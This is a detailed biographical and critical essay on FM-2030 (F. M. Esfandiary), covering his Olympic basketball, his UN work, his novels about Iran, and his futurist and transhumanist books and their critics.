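# The life and career of FM-2030 (F. M. Esfandiary), novelist and futurist

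## Childhood, the 1948 Olympics and the United Nations, 1930–1954

Fereidoun M. Esfandiary (1930–2000) was an Iranian-American novelist, teacher and futurist who took the legal name FM-2030 in 1988. He published three novels about Iran and the Middle East between 1959 and 1966, then spent the rest of his life teaching and writing about how technology would change society. He is now known mostly for this later work, especially his early advocacy of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Before he became a novelist, Esfandiary, a diplomat's son, played Olympic basketball at 17 and worked for two years in his early twenties at a United Nations commission on Palestine.

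### The sources for his early life

The main source for checking any account of his life is the New York Public Library's *F. M. Esfandiary / FM-2030 papers* (2013), a guide to 59 boxes of his letters, notebooks, manuscripts and photographs. Four donors, including the lawyer Flora Schnall, who had a long relationship with him, gave the boxes to the library in 2002. The guide's short biography gives definite dates but no references. SNAC's *Esfandiary, F. M*, an entry in an online directory of archives, reprints it word for word, so the two count as one source. The papers are sparser for his earlier years. The letters start in 1943, the photographs in 1947 and the main run of early notebooks in 1950. The date books in which he noted each day's activities begin only in 1960.

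Two magazine articles quote from his private writing. Benjamin Tiven's *The Future Takes Forever*, in Bidoun, draws on his papers in New York, and Alex Mar's *Man of the Future* quotes what he wrote to a friend about his journey to the Olympics and on to California. For these years, such letters are more useful than anything he later told the press, because by then he had stopped answering questions about his past. Interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Are You Ready?* (1989), he dismissed questions about his birthplace, family and education, and said that the question of a person's nationality "should be obsolete".

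Tiven found mock interviews in FM-2030's notebooks in which he answered "Where are you from?" with "I am from the future." Natasha Vita-More, a former partner, wrote in a tribute for the magazine Cryonics (2000) that he saw no need to emphasise his past, and that within hours of his death the press published what he had concealed. Much of the familiar account of his childhood therefore reached a wide public through obituaries, which he could not confirm or correct.

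### Family and schooling

Esfandiary was born in Brussels on 15 October 1930. His father, A. H. Sadigh Esfandiary, was an Iranian diplomat from 1920 to 1960. According to the New York Public Library, the younger Esfandiary spent his youth travelling between European countries, Afghanistan, Iran and India. He went to primary school in Iran and England and to secondary school in Jerusalem, then under British rule.

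According to three accounts, he lived in 17 countries as a child. An Associated Press report of July 2000, excerpted in an earlier issue of Cryonics (2000), gives that figure by age 11, Mar gives it before age 12, and Olympedia, a database of Olympic athletes and results, gives it for his childhood. None of them lists the countries, and the library's guide does not give the figure. Counting Belgium, where he was born, the guide names six places. The others are Iran, England, Afghanistan, India and Palestine. Palestine may not belong in the count, since he went there for secondary school and was probably past 11 by then.

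The guide's phrase "European countries" could cover several more. But 17 countries in 11 years means a new one about every eight months, which is hard to reconcile with living in them all and attending primary school in two. The figure may include every country the family passed through. A safer claim is that he grew up in at least half a dozen countries on two continents.

The library's guide names the Jerusalem school as "Colleges Des Freres". Both the guide and Mar call it Jesuit, which is almost certainly a mistake. *Collège des Frères* means "the Brothers' college", the usual name in the Middle East for schools of the De La Salle Brothers, a separate Catholic teaching order that ran the Jerusalem college. The error matters little for his biography, but it suggests that the guide can be wrong on details outside the papers themselves.

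He learned several languages during these years. By Mar's account he spoke Arabic, Hebrew, English and French, and he also corresponded with family and friends in Persian. He was already interested in America, and in Jerusalem he filled a notebook with the names and addresses of Hollywood studios and their stars, including Joan Crawford and Clark Gable.

Schnall recalled in Cryonics that Esfandiary and his sisters, when very young, saw someone kill a pet lamb and became vegetarians for life. She was repeating a family story from about sixty years earlier, so its details may be unreliable. But he did later argue for ethical vegetarianism in discussion groups, alongside abundance and immortality.

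### The 1948 Olympics

Iran sent its first Olympic team to the 1948 Games in London. Esfandiary, at 17, was one of 13 basketball players on the team of 36 men, who competed in five sports. In a letter that Mar quotes, he called the plane he took from Tehran "an enormous and luxurious flying machine". In London he marvelled at athletes such as the American centre Bob Kurland.

The basketball tournament had 23 teams, which played first in groups. The lower-placed teams then played knockout matches for ninth place and below. Iran won one game on the court.

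| Stage | Opponent | Iran's result |
|---|---|---|
| Group D | France | Lost 30–62 |
| Group D | Ireland | Won 49–22 |
| Group D | Mexico | Lost 27–68 |
| Group D | Cuba | Lost 30–63 |
| Places 9–16 | Canada | Lost 25–81 |
| Places 13–16 | Hungary | Won by walkover |
| Final placing match | Cuba | Lost 36–70 |

The scores come from Olympedia's *Basketball, Men*, which labels the second game against Cuba as the match for 15th place but puts Cuba 13th and Iran 14th in its final ranking. Whoever entered the results probably swapped the labels of the last two placing matches.

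The number of games is also in dispute. Olympedia's *Hossein Soroudi*, the entry for one of Esfandiary's team-mates, credits Soroudi with playing in "all five matches" and ends Iran's tournament with the defeat by Canada, leaving out the second loss to Cuba. Six games and a walkover is the better count, because the second Cuba game has a recorded score and its result fits the two teams' final order.

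Esfandiary did not play in all of them. FIBA, basketball's world federation, spells his name differently, and its page *Fereydoun Esfandiari* credits him with four games and an average of 2.0 points, or eight of the 197 points Iran scored in the tournament. The page does not identify the four games, and its zeros for rebounds and assists probably mean only that nobody recorded them. It also gives no date of birth, but the squad list contains only one player of that name.

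Olympedia lists him only in basketball at the 1948 Games, though some later accounts describe him as a wrestler or fencer there. The lists of competitors rule out both. Iran's seven wrestlers were Mansour Raeisi, Hassan Saadian, Ali Ghaffari, Abbas Zandi, Abbas Hariri, Mansour Mirghavami and Abolghasem Sakhdari, and the country entered no fencers.

It is not known how the stories arose. He looked like a wrestler, and his friend Nena O'Neill wrote in Cryonics of his "expansive wrestler's chest". The fencing story may come from confusion with Freydoun Malkom, a fencer with the same first name who became the first Iranian to compete at any Olympics, at Paris in 1900.

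### California and the UN Conciliation Commission

After the Games, Esfandiary spent a few months in Europe and then went to the United States for college. According to Mar, New York astonished him with its size and its activity through the night. In Los Angeles he toured the Warner Bros. lot and spotted some of the actors from his Jerusalem notebook. He began his studies at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1949, transferred to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and graduated in 1952. The published accounts do not mention what he studied.

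Esfandiary went from UCLA to the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine, where he stayed until 1954. The UN General Assembly had created the Commission in December 1948, during the first Arab-Israeli war, to help the two sides reach a final settlement. Its mandate also covered the future status of Jerusalem and the return, resettlement and compensation of refugees. France, Turkey and the United States were its members. By the time Esfandiary arrived, its peace conferences at Lausanne (1949) and Paris (1951) had failed, and it was turning to narrower matters such as the refugees' blocked bank accounts and the property they had left behind.

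Accounts of his role differ. The New York Public Library and Olympedia both write that he "served on" the Commission. Vice goes further, saying he "served as a diplomat on" it. The library's shorter catalogue description, which SNAC reproduces, says he worked as a diplomat for the United Nations and does not mention the Commission. Tiven is the most careful, describing "a two-year stint at" the Commission.

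Esfandiary cannot have been a member of the Commission, because its members were states, each of which appointed a representative, and Iran was not among them. He was also 21 and just out of university. He most likely held a staff post, perhaps a junior one, in the secretariat that did the Commission's daily work. "Diplomat" may be a loose description of that job, or it may come from his father's profession.

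No published account gives his title or duties, or explains how he got the post. His qualifications included schooling in Jerusalem before the war, a knowledge of Arabic and Hebrew, and fluency in English and French, the working languages of the UN secretariat. His UN identification is among the personal documents at the New York Public Library and might show his rank.

### Travel, the UN and a world without borders

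In his later books Esfandiary predicted that nations would fade away and that people would stop defining themselves by nationality. The New York Public Library traces this idea to his "nomadic youth" and his experience at the UN. Tiven describes him as "baptized" in the Olympics and the United Nations, two models of a possible global future.

A few facts make the idea plausible. O'Neill, who met him in the 1960s, recalled in *Cryonics* that he already called himself a citizen of the world. In September 1972 he dismissed the Arab-Israeli conflict in the *New York Times* as a "monumental bore" and argued that the world was evolving past the concept of a national homeland. Two years at a commission that could not get the parties to agree would partly explain that impatience. But neither the library nor Tiven quotes a passage in which he makes the connection himself.

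The Olympics fit the theory badly. In his 1989 book *Are You a Transhuman?* he condemned all competitions, from the Olympic Games to the Academy Awards, as "divisive and inefficient" behaviour, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. The early letters that Mar quotes are about an airliner, a skyscraper, dance halls, cars and girls, and do not mention nations or their disappearance. Mar sees in them the birth of Esfandiary's vision of "an abundant, limitless future". Because the letters date from the time, the origin of his belief in plenty is better documented in these years than that of his rejection of borders.

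His notebooks from 1950 to 1958 are the obvious place to look for more, since they cover his time at both UCLA and the UN. The New York Public Library describes them as a guide to the philosophical and psychological background of his thought, but neither Tiven nor Mar quotes them on the Commission. The change seems to have come slowly. In a 1957 *New York Times Magazine* piece that Tiven cites, published three years after he left the UN to write, he introduced himself as "an Iranian now living in the United States".

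## Three novels about Iran and the Middle East, 1954–1966

Esfandiary's 1957 article was about mental illness in Asia and Africa. According to Tiven in Bidoun, he described himself in it as "a freelance writer specializing in the study of the social problems" of under-developed societies. He was 26 or 27 and had not yet published a book. The description suits the novels that followed, each about a Middle Eastern society whose customs harm the people living in it.

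After leaving the UN, he moved to Barrow Street in Greenwich Village, New York's bohemian quarter. The New York Public Library has his letters from the neighbourhood, and the earliest of his writings in its collection date from 1954. He wrote reviews and opinion pieces for the *New York Times*, the *Nation*, the *Saturday Review* and the *Village Voice*. According to the library, he also had homes in Los Angeles, Paris and Tehran during these years. The Tehran address may have been his family's, since few freelance writers could have paid for four homes.

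### *The Day of Sacrifice*

McDowell, Obolensky published Esfandiary's first novel in New York on 21 August 1959. The library's guide dates the book to 1960, although it counts his years as a novelist from 1959. The 1960 date probably comes from the Heinemann edition, since Open Library's catalogue record, *Day of Sacrifice* (2024), lists that edition under 1960 and the American one under 1959.

The hero of *The Day of Sacrifice*, KiaNoush, is a young man without convictions in 1950s Tehran, where everyone around him is taking sides. According to the publisher's summary on Goodreads, he learns of a plot to murder the Minister of the Interior. His father, an imposing man of the old school, urges him to stop it, and he agrees. Readers in Tehran would have found the plot realistic, because a member of an Islamist group had shot dead the prime minister, Ali Razmara, in 1951.

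In *The Day of Sacrifice*, KiaNoush is incapable of acting. Kirkus Reviews describes him as a man who believes in his own independence, feels guilty about it and retreats into his ideas and a love affair. He fails to carry out his father's order, and the authorities arrest him as the assassin, though he is innocent. He accepts the sentence because he sees the crime as a symbolic murder of his father, and he looks forward to death as a release.

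The library's guide includes authoritarian family life among the "social tyrannies" of the Middle East that Esfandiary criticised, and he deals with it most directly in this novel. The son can neither obey his father nor comfortably defy him, and he feels free only once he is about to die. Esfandiary remained hostile to family authority for the rest of his career, but he came to see death as the worst of human misfortunes and campaigned against it.

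Kirkus's reviewer found the hero's conflict poignant but the tone derivative of Kafka and Camus, and thought the book lacked "the scope and vitality of a truly compelling novel". Tiven, however, reports that the "New York Herald" hailed it as one of the best of the year. He must mean the *Herald Tribune*, because the *Herald* had merged with the *Tribune* in 1924. He also says the book was translated into eleven languages. The library's figure of twelve covers all three novels, so both may be right.

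According to Tiven, the US State Department also put the book on a reading list for employees. The publisher's description in Open Library's *Identity Card* (2008) makes the stronger claim that one of Esfandiary's first two novels was "required reading for the American Foreign Service", the department's diplomatic corps. Both claims probably refer to the same list, and Tiven's wording is safer. Diplomats would have read the novel to learn about Iran, an American ally, so its place on the list is weak evidence of its quality as fiction.

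### *The Beggar*

Esfandiary's second novel, a 141-page parable about a disabled person in an Arab village, came out on 20 September 1965. Kirkus Reviews (1965) places the village in Syria. Time's *Books* column retold much of the plot.

Ali has weak legs as a baby. After he falls a few times, his mother decides he is a permanent invalid. The villagers suspect he could learn to walk, but they carry him everywhere and feel virtuous for it. By the time he is a man he can do nothing but beg, so his neighbours help him make a platform on wheels, and he sits in the market with a tin cup.

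Ali tries to support a poor widow and her daughter, and the widow sometimes lets him share her bed. One night she dreams that her daughter will die unless she gives five lire to the poor. Ali goes to beg his acquaintances for the money but, out of pique, sends word that he cannot get it. When he finally brings it to her hut, she has locked herself in with Ahmad, a woodcutter, to earn the money from him.

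Ali hides in a shed about 30 feet downhill and falls asleep. The smell of smoke wakes him, and he drags himself up the slope to save the widow, but it takes him half an hour. The villagers find her and Ahmad dead in bed and Ali lying in the mud outside. The authorities jail him, convict him, cut off his hands and let him go.

Time's reviewer read the book as an attack on the idea of justice. In this reading, all people share in one man's guilt, and "punishment is itself a crime". The plot supports the idea of shared guilt well. The villagers' pity made Ali too weak to reach the fire in time, so they share responsibility for the scene that convicts him. As punishment, he loses the hands he used to move his platform and hold his cup, and he leaves prison more dependent than before.

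The claim that punishment as such is a crime is weaker, because Ali is innocent and almost anyone would agree that maiming an innocent man is wrong. To support the claim, Esfandiary would have needed a beggar who had really set the fire.

The critics contradicted each other even on the prose. Time admired the novel's "remarkably stylish English", while Kirkus found that "everything lacks style and the characters barely exist". Kirkus also complained that the dialogue went over each event repeatedly, and thought that many writers would have needed only three pages for the story. Part of the disagreement is about what a parable should do. Time's reviewer was interested in the idea, which thin characters do little to weaken.

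The trouble again begins in the family. A mother's tenderness harms Ali, much as a father's orders harmed KiaNoush in *The Day of Sacrifice*. In the 1970s Esfandiary proposed replacing the nuclear family with looser communities in which children would not depend emotionally on their parents, which would have addressed both problems.

### *Identity Card*

Grove Press published the third and last novel in 1966. Tiven calls it semi-autobiographical. Its hero, Daryoush Aryana, is a Western-educated Iranian of about forty who left Iran as a boy with an uncle, grew up, studied and taught in America, and then lived for a long time in Paris. Esfandiary was a few years younger and had spent his childhood moving with a diplomat's family, but he also had a home in Paris and knew Iran partly from a distance.

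*A Persian Parable of Losing One's Homeland*, by the critic Volker Kaminski, gives the fullest account of the story. The German website Qantara published it in 2009. Aryana returns to Tehran out of homesickness, but within three weeks the city feels foreign to him and he decides to leave. He can't go until he replaces his lost identity card, the *shenasnameh*, which records an Iranian's birth and parentage. Officials assure him that this is a formality.

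The search takes weeks. He goes from place to place, including the Registry Office and the police station, and each official passes him on to another. He also goes to parties, has a love affair and meets an old friend, Kourosh. The offices become grander and the encounters more grotesque, until he is dealing with politicians at the top of the government. In the end he gets a promise that the Minister of War will personally order his card.

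Nobody refuses Aryana. One civil servant claims to be "overwhelmed" that Aryana would "deign to speak" with him, and others are just as flattering. Kaminski explains that this elaborate courtesy, which Iranians call *taarof*, hides a rigidity that Aryana can rarely break through. It works better than rudeness would, because he gets only compliments and another appointment, with no refusal to complain about or appeal.

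Aryana makes things worse by being frank with the people whose help he needs. At a garden party he mocks the poems that people recite in honour of the guests. He ridicules civil servants who failed to keep appointments, and he accuses officials of serving a despotic, corrupt and backward state. Even Kourosh does not understand him, and shows him letters Aryana once wrote from abroad about how much he wanted to come home. Aryana cannot explain the letters away, and he is angry with Iran partly because he had longed for it.

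The search takes place amid political violence. Esfandiary drew on real clashes between government troops and supporters of the National Front, the movement of Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister overthrown in the 1953 coup that restored the shah's power. Kaminski describes the situation as close to civil war. When Aryana reaches the politicians, he finds their world "no less irrational, no less medieval and disgusting than the bureaucracy".

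Two passages show how Esfandiary mixed satire into this. The Iranian critic Safdar Taghizadeh, in *داستانهای خارجی درباره ایران* ("Foreign Stories about Iran"), quotes from the novel a primary-school pupil's essay on Nader Shah, the eighteenth-century conqueror. The child praises him as brave, just and humane, then reports in the same admiring tone that he killed his brother and uncle at 19, ordered his own son blinded and killed thousands of people. Elsewhere a character explains that Iran has no political parties under an iron-fisted leader, and that everybody founds one as soon as the grip loosens.

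Aryana finally gets his papers, but according to Kirkus Reviews, his body turns up the next day "in one of the narrow alleys of the Old City". Tiven adds that he has lost the card again and dies anonymous. The Kirkus reviewer wondered whether he was killed for his remarks about the regime or whether his death was only symbolic. The reviewer also suspected irony in the name, since Daryoush is the Persian form of Darius, the warrior-king. The surname supports this reading, because Ariana is an ancient name for the Iranian lands, yet Aryana cannot prove to Iran who he is.

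The library's guide connects the book's "existentialist critique of bureaucracy" to a theme that national identity is meaningless. In an interview that Kaminski summarises, the novel's translator, the Bulgarian-born German writer Ilija Trojanow, argued instead that its central theme was the lack of a homeland, which millions of uprooted people experienced in the twentieth century.

The plot gives more support to Trojanow. Aryana comes back because he misses Iran, and his foreignness there makes him miserable. Esfandiary's hostility to the state's power over a person's identity and his contempt for officials were already complete. But he did not conclude that people would be happier without a nationality until *Optimism One*, four years later.

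### Censorship and his standing in Iran

Esfandiary reportedly had trouble getting the book out of Iran. Kaminski writes that Esfandiary wrote it while living there, and that someone at a Tehran post office confiscated the manuscript. It reached America only after he or a helper had retyped it, presumably from a draft or a carbon copy. Taghizadeh writes that Esfandiary could not publish in Iran because of censorship, sent a copy of the manuscript to America and had it printed there with the help of friends. Taghizadeh does not mention a confiscation.

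The two versions are compatible, but neither writer names a source, and the story that the novel went missing in a government office resembles its plot, about a missing document, closely enough to raise some doubt. The biographical note under Kaminski's review also repeats the mistake that Esfandiary was an Olympic fencer. The novel's manuscripts and corrected typescripts at the New York Public Library may show whether someone retyped it.

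Taghizadeh is probably wrong to date the writing of the novel to the Iranian year 1345, which began in March 1966. That would have left Esfandiary about nine months to write the book, get it to New York and have it published. Taghizadeh probably gave the year of publication, and Esfandiary probably wrote the novel somewhat earlier.

It is also unclear how much time he could spend in Iran. When *The Beggar* came out, Time reported that he had in recent years "found it inadvisable to live in Iran" because of the criticism in his first novel. Yet the library says he had a residence in Tehran then, and Kaminski says he was living in Iran when he wrote the third novel. He may have gone back for long visits without settling there, and his date books would show when. None of these accounts mentions an arrest, a charge or a formal ban on entering the country. His father's years in the diplomatic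 service may have given him some protection, though no source claims this.

The book found Iranian readers anyway. Taghizadeh recalls that the press could not even print the titles of such novels, but travellers risked bringing copies in. Intellectuals who read English passed them around secretly and discussed them in literary and university circles, and the author's name gradually became known. Taghizadeh wrote this after the 1979 revolution, when attacking the shah was safe and expected, so his praise for the book's exposure of tyranny is partly political. His description of how the copies circulated is more valuable, because he was writing for Iranians who could remember those years.

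### Critics, rediscovery and a place in Iranian-American fiction

American critics were less impressed. Kirkus Reviews judged that Esfandiary lacked the grace with which Gogol and Kafka had treated the same themes. Its reviewer called the novel "a dilated short story, listlessly composed", and found the satire slim, the atmosphere sketchy and the argument about revolution and reaction perfunctory. Another reviewer, whom Tiven cites without naming, thought the novel's real subject was the author's love-hate relationship with Iran, and found this sometimes distracting.

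When Trojanow's German translation appeared in his world literature series, *Weltlese*, in 2009, Kaminski praised the novel's grim humour and found it gripping to the end. He also thought its use of real political events succeeded, though Kirkus's reviewer had thought it failed. Trojanow told another interviewer for Qantara, Nimet Seker, that the novel had lost none of its relevance under Iran's clerical rulers.

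Kaminski is more convincing than the Kirkus reviewer about the officials' politeness, which he explains in detail and the reviewer dismisses as "official gobbledygook". The complaint about length is harder to answer. A story in which one office leads to another is repetitive by design, and readers will differ on how much repetition they can enjoy.

The novels are of historical interest whatever their quality, because Esfandiary was a very early Iranian novelist in English. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Fiction, ii(f)* begins the modern history of fiction by Persians in other languages with Amineh Pakravan, who wrote her first novel, in French, in 1925. When the novelist Nahid Rachlin died in 2025, her *New York Times* obituary, quoted in Shelf Awareness' *Rediscover* (2025), called her "one of the first Iranians to write a novel in English". Her debut, *Foreigner*, came out in 1978, 19 years after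 Esfandiary's *The Day of Sacrifice*.

Taghizadeh discusses *Identity Card* and Rachlin's *Foreigner* in the same essay. Rachlin's heroine, Feri, is an Iranian biologist living comfortably in America with her husband. Like Aryana, she goes back to Iran and at first feels out of place, but she gives up her job and marriage and stays. Aryana, by contrast, goes home out of longing and within three weeks wants only to leave.

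Esfandiary's own choices may partly explain why readers forgot him as a novelist. After 1966 he published no more fiction, and he stopped describing himself as an Iranian in America. eReads reissued *Identity Card* as a paperback in December 1999, seven months before he died, and electronic editions of *Identity Card* and *The Day of Sacrifice* followed in 2002. They have not found many readers, and *The Day of Sacrifice* has only four ratings on Goodreads.

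## Teaching and writing about the future, 1966–1979

Within four years of *Identity Card*, Esfandiary was teaching a course on the future of humanity and had published a book about it. The library's biography on SNAC attributes the change mainly to his politics. He found the conflicts of the Middle East increasingly hard to follow and turned to the protest movements of the 1960s, which were spreading across borders. He wanted to give those movements a common intellectual basis, and imagined a worldwide conversation that would slowly dissolve national and racial prejudice.

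Tiven, in Bidoun, suggests a more practical motive. In 1966 Time ran an essay called "The Futurists: Looking Toward A.D. 2000", and the World Future Society began bringing together sociologists, business leaders, politicians and science fiction writers. Forecasting was becoming a profession with a large public, and Tiven thinks Esfandiary was keen to make a new career in it. This motive and the idealistic one are compatible, and both are plausible.

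The change may also have been more gradual than the list of his books suggests. Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari* (2006), a profile in an online arts magazine, quotes an undated interview whose writer compared him with Albert Camus, calling Camus a pessimist and Esfandiary an optimist. The writer said Esfandiary was convinced that technology and contact between cultures would end human misery and that people would eventually escape even death. The interview may date from his years as a novelist, since the profile puts it next to *The Day of Sacrifice* and the comparison with Camus makes most sense for a novelist. If so, he already held his main ideas while he was writing fiction.

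### The New School course

Esfandiary first taught futurism, the study and promotion of long-range ideas about society and technology, at the New School for Social Research in New York. In 1989 he told the Los Angeles Times that he had started in the mid-1960s, before anyone recognised such a field. He said the course was called "Toward New Concepts of the Human" and that the school listed it under Social Activism. Twelve students came to the first class, which people considered "a little weird". He recalled talking even then about solar satellites, electronic democracy and life after the family.

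According to the guide to his papers at the New York Public Library, the course began in 1969 in the Sociology department as "Toward a New Concept of Man". That title is probably the original, because "man" was normal usage at the time, and by 1989 FM-2030 was testing readers on whether their vocabulary was up to date. Social Activism may have been a heading in the school's catalogue.

The 1969 date is also better supported. The library holds his course descriptions, lecture notes and students' comments. FM-2030 gave the earlier date from memory during a publicity tour, and it made him more of a pioneer. Even the Los Angeles Times article says his new book grew out of courses he had taught over "the past two decades", which points to 1969. He may have given talks before then, and his date books would show them.

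The date matters because, according to Mahmag, he introduced the word "transhuman", his term for a person in transition from the present human form to a later one, while teaching at the New School in 1966. That is three years before the library's date for his teaching there. The word's use in print is easier to trace. *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier's 2024 history of transhumanist ideas about world order, lists his 1974 essay "Transhumans-2000".

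According to the guide, he wanted the course to develop an image of humanity free of "alienation, estrangement and identity crisis". Those are the themes of his last novel, *Identity Card*, so he was partly teaching against it. The course ran until autumn 1975, by which time the school listed it under futuristics, another name for futurism. According to the library's biography, he taught futuristics there in cooperation with the World Future Society until 1977, so he presumably gave other courses after this one ended.

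### *Optimism One*

W. W. Norton published *Optimism One: The Emerging Radicalism* in 1970. One of the best guides to its text is "Optimism One; Up-Wingers", a 1974 review in the libertarian magazine *Reason* by William Danks, a doctoral student of futuristics. Danks loved *Optimism One*, was disappointed by *Up-Wingers*, and quoted extensively from both.

Esfandiary began by arguing that "no civilization of the past was great," because all of them rested on subjugation and murder. The richest aristocrat of ancient Greece or the Renaissance, he argued, had less comfort, leisure and protection from death than an ordinary worker in a modern community. He blamed history books for making people nostalgic. He especially criticized romantics in Asia and Africa who, in his view, spent fortunes inventing a glorious history for their countries. He had satirized the same habit in *Identity Card* through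 the schoolchild's admiring essay on the murderous Nader Shah.

In the second part, "Phony Theorizings of Western Cynics", he rejected common complaints about modern life, denying that the present was more violent than the past, that people had less privacy, that machines dehumanised them and that they were losing their identities. The modern young person, he wrote, was "gladly disencumbering himself" of identity. He predicted that in the next century people would call themselves global or moon-based instead of naming a country.

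In the last part, on politics, he predicted that technology would make everything abundant and that space travel and global communication would make nations obsolete. He now found both democracy and socialism too modest, and wanted "instant universal participation that will do away with the very institution of government".

His case against nostalgia is strong on disease and early death, which affected rich and poor alike before modern medicine. But he also claimed that the world had never been better off "in any way". Nuclear weapons were an obvious exception, since in 1970 two governments had enough of them to destroy most of the world's large cities. A bad past also doesn't guarantee a good future, so he needed to show that people would use their growing power well, which he mostly took for granted.

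He was more persuasive when he wrote about critics of technology in rich countries. Many Westerners, he wrote, wanted the East "to remain cross-legged and contemplative" while they built better lives for themselves. Bell and Taillandier explain that he thought such critics romanticised poverty and denied other peoples the right to develop. He had written three novels about what poverty and custom did to people in the Middle East, which made his criticism more credible.

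### *Up-Wingers*

*Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* (1973) is about a hundred pages shorter than *Optimism One*. Esfandiary was working towards a fast, stripped-down English that he called "Unilang", and he later said that he wanted to approximate the rhythm of electronics. According to Tiven, Unilang did away with adjectives, but the book still contains plenty of them. It does omit some commas, as in the statement that Up-Wingers accept "no tragedy as irreversible no goals as unattainable".

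That line comes from a passage that Thomas quotes in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a recent critique of the idea. In the passage, Esfandiary accuses a "Right-Left establishment" of wanting to preserve the "evolutionary status quo". He thought conservatives, liberals and left-wing radicals were all "down", because they accepted the basic human predicament and argued only about how to improve life within it. Up-Wingers wanted to abolish that predicament, including ageing, death and confinement to one planet.

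Thomas objects that a politics without limits is a view from nowhere, since people always live in particular circumstances, and that technology cannot settle their disagreements about values. The objection is a good one even if Esfandiary was right about the technology, because people who never aged would still have to decide who got the treatment first and how many children to have.

Esfandiary wrote that marriage "must go" and that creating a life was too important a decision to leave to one person or couple. He proposed that young people be encouraged, "perhaps even required", to deposit sperm or eggs and body cells at a National Child Center. At a World Child Center sponsored by the United Nations, geneticists, demographers and environmentalists would work to reduce the number of births and raise the "quality" of the newborn. Bell and Taillandier call this a global eugenic programme,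 though Esfandiary did not use the term. He also looked forward to artificial wombs, which would free women from childbearing.

He proposed replacing the family home and the city with "mobilia". Farsight's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020), a sceptical essay on his predictions, compares mobilia to a mixture of commune and luxury hotel. People would check in for company and check out when they liked, without obligations, and children would belong to everyone.

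All this gave the planners enormous power. It is odd that Esfandiary, having written *Identity Card*, wanted to put human reproduction under an international agency.

Danks noticed a related contradiction. Early in the book, Esfandiary warns against structuring the future through elaborate plans, but he then calls for a United Nations Technological Council, shared property and a ban on sports contests. Some of Danks's objections will persuade only libertarians, but this one doesn't depend on libertarian views.

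Death was the greatest problem he wanted technology to solve. As Tiven summarises his reasoning, doctors could already restart a stopped heart, transplant a living one or substitute an artificial organ, and once surgeons could move a human brain into a new human, bionic or robotic body, the practical result would be immortality. When people objected that dying was natural, he answered "then the hell with nature".

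The last step is the weak one, because the brain ages too and a new body would only delay its death. Esfandiary had other hopes, including genetic engineering and cryonics, the storage of a legally dead body at very low temperature in case future medicine can revive it. In the meantime, he recommended a good diet, exercise and avoiding stress.

### *Telespheres* and the machines

*Telespheres* (1977) is about services in a post-industrial society, one that depends more on information and automation than on factory labour. Esfandiary described telespheres that could provide education, medicine, shopping and banking instantly to anyone anywhere, and called the first two "teleducation" and "telemedicine". This filled a gap in *Up-Wingers*. People put up with cities partly because schools, hospitals and shops are there, and they could move between mobilia much more easily if those services were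 available everywhere.

Esfandiary expected robots to run factories, and he wrote of "cybernation", the automation of economic, political and scientific activity through decentralised computer networks. The networks would also let everyone vote directly on public questions, making parliaments and leaders unnecessary. He imagined tiny computers in the body and brain that would store information and link people's minds, and supercomputers that would predict climate changes and help prevent them.

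Esfandiary welcomed the end of work. According to Bell and Taillandier, he thought capitalists and socialists equally "doctrinaire" because both were attached to work. He also believed that cybernation would spread abundance "without significant redistribution of wealth". That could happen if machines made everything so cheap that it hardly mattered who owned the machines. Danks complained that Esfandiary never explained how anyone would organise production, and without a plan for that, the owners of the robots might keep most of what the robots made.

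Esfandiary considered the dangers of machines mainly to dismiss them. In *Optimism One* he denied that machines dehumanised people or reduced privacy. Yet he expected future technology to make privacy obsolete, which concedes much of what the critics feared. None of the commentators quotes a passage in which he worries about machines failing or escaping human control. Danks, however, worried about who would control the machines, and warned that a computer would only help a government do "the same wrong things more effectively than before".

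Esfandiary's support for electronic democracy was hard to reconcile with his complaint in *Up-Wingers* that politicians could not pursue distant goals because they were too vulnerable to "the whims of the conservative masses". Under electronic democracy, those masses would decide everything directly. He must have expected technology and education to change their minds first, but in that case the voting system could not be what brought about the new world.

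### "A Plague on Both Your Tribes"

On 4 September 1972 the *New York Times* published "A Plague on Both Your Tribes", an article in which Esfandiary applied his general theory to the Arab-Israeli conflict, which he knew at first hand.

Esfandiary wrote that other nations were "rapidly patching up their differences", and he had some reason to think so, since President Nixon had visited both Beijing and Moscow that year. He also cited a United Nations study of young people around the world that described them as more adaptable than their elders, with a stronger sense of world solidarity. From this he concluded that the idea of a national homeland was becoming obsolete. He therefore thought Arabs and Israelis were "acting like adolescents" over something that would soon cease to matter, and he ended, "Let us get on with it."

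The next day members of Black September, a Palestinian group, took Israeli athletes and coaches hostage in the Olympic Village at Munich. Eleven Israelis, a West German police officer and five of the eight attackers died. Esfandiary had been an Olympian himself.

The attack the next morning exposed a weakness in Esfandiary's method, though the timing was bad luck and a single attack cannot refute a forecast about the direction of the world. He used "obsolete" to mean both that something would disappear and that it no longer deserved serious attention, but the second does not follow from the first. A conflict that is certain to end in a century may still kill people every year until then, and someone needs to deal with it. In Tiven's summary, the article contains no proposal on refugees, property or Jerusalem, the matters on which Esfandiary's old Commission had worked.

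His evidence about the young was weak for a similar reason. A worldwide study describes the average young person, and the people who keep a war going may not resemble that average. Several of the gunmen at Munich, for example, were barely out of their teens.

Esfandiary could reply that he was writing about the long term. In another passage that Tiven quotes, Esfandiary wrote that people would no longer be content with civil rights or self-determination and now wanted "cosmic rights", including the freedom to roam the universe. On this view, humanity as a whole was progressing, even if one region took longer. A century earlier, many people would have thought lasting peace between France and Germany just as unlikely, but by 1972 the two countries were partners in a common market.

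This is a reasonable defence of the forecast but not of the article, in which he told his readers to get on with it now. A long-range forecast also needs a date, or no event can count against it. In a magazine article of June 1981, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, he expected the world to be at "a new orbit in history" around 2010. If that was also his date for the end of national homelands, he was badly wrong about the Middle East.

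### The Up-Wingers and their critics

A group of admirers took its name from *Up-Wingers*. Bell and Taillandier, who used Esfandiary's papers, describe a small New York futurist group that he coordinated from 1976 to 1987. Tiven, who also used the papers, describes a crowd of science fiction enthusiasts and Los Angeles suburbanites. Both accounts may be right, because by the 1970s Esfandiary was living in both cities.

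The group had a short manifesto of its own, which Mahmag reprints and which Bell and Taillandier date to about 1980. The members wanted to overcome ageing and death, colonise the solar system and spread telespheres and electronic democracy. They would not run for office or seek power. They called themselves "catalysts", who would inform and inspire people, and "activists", who would launch projects.

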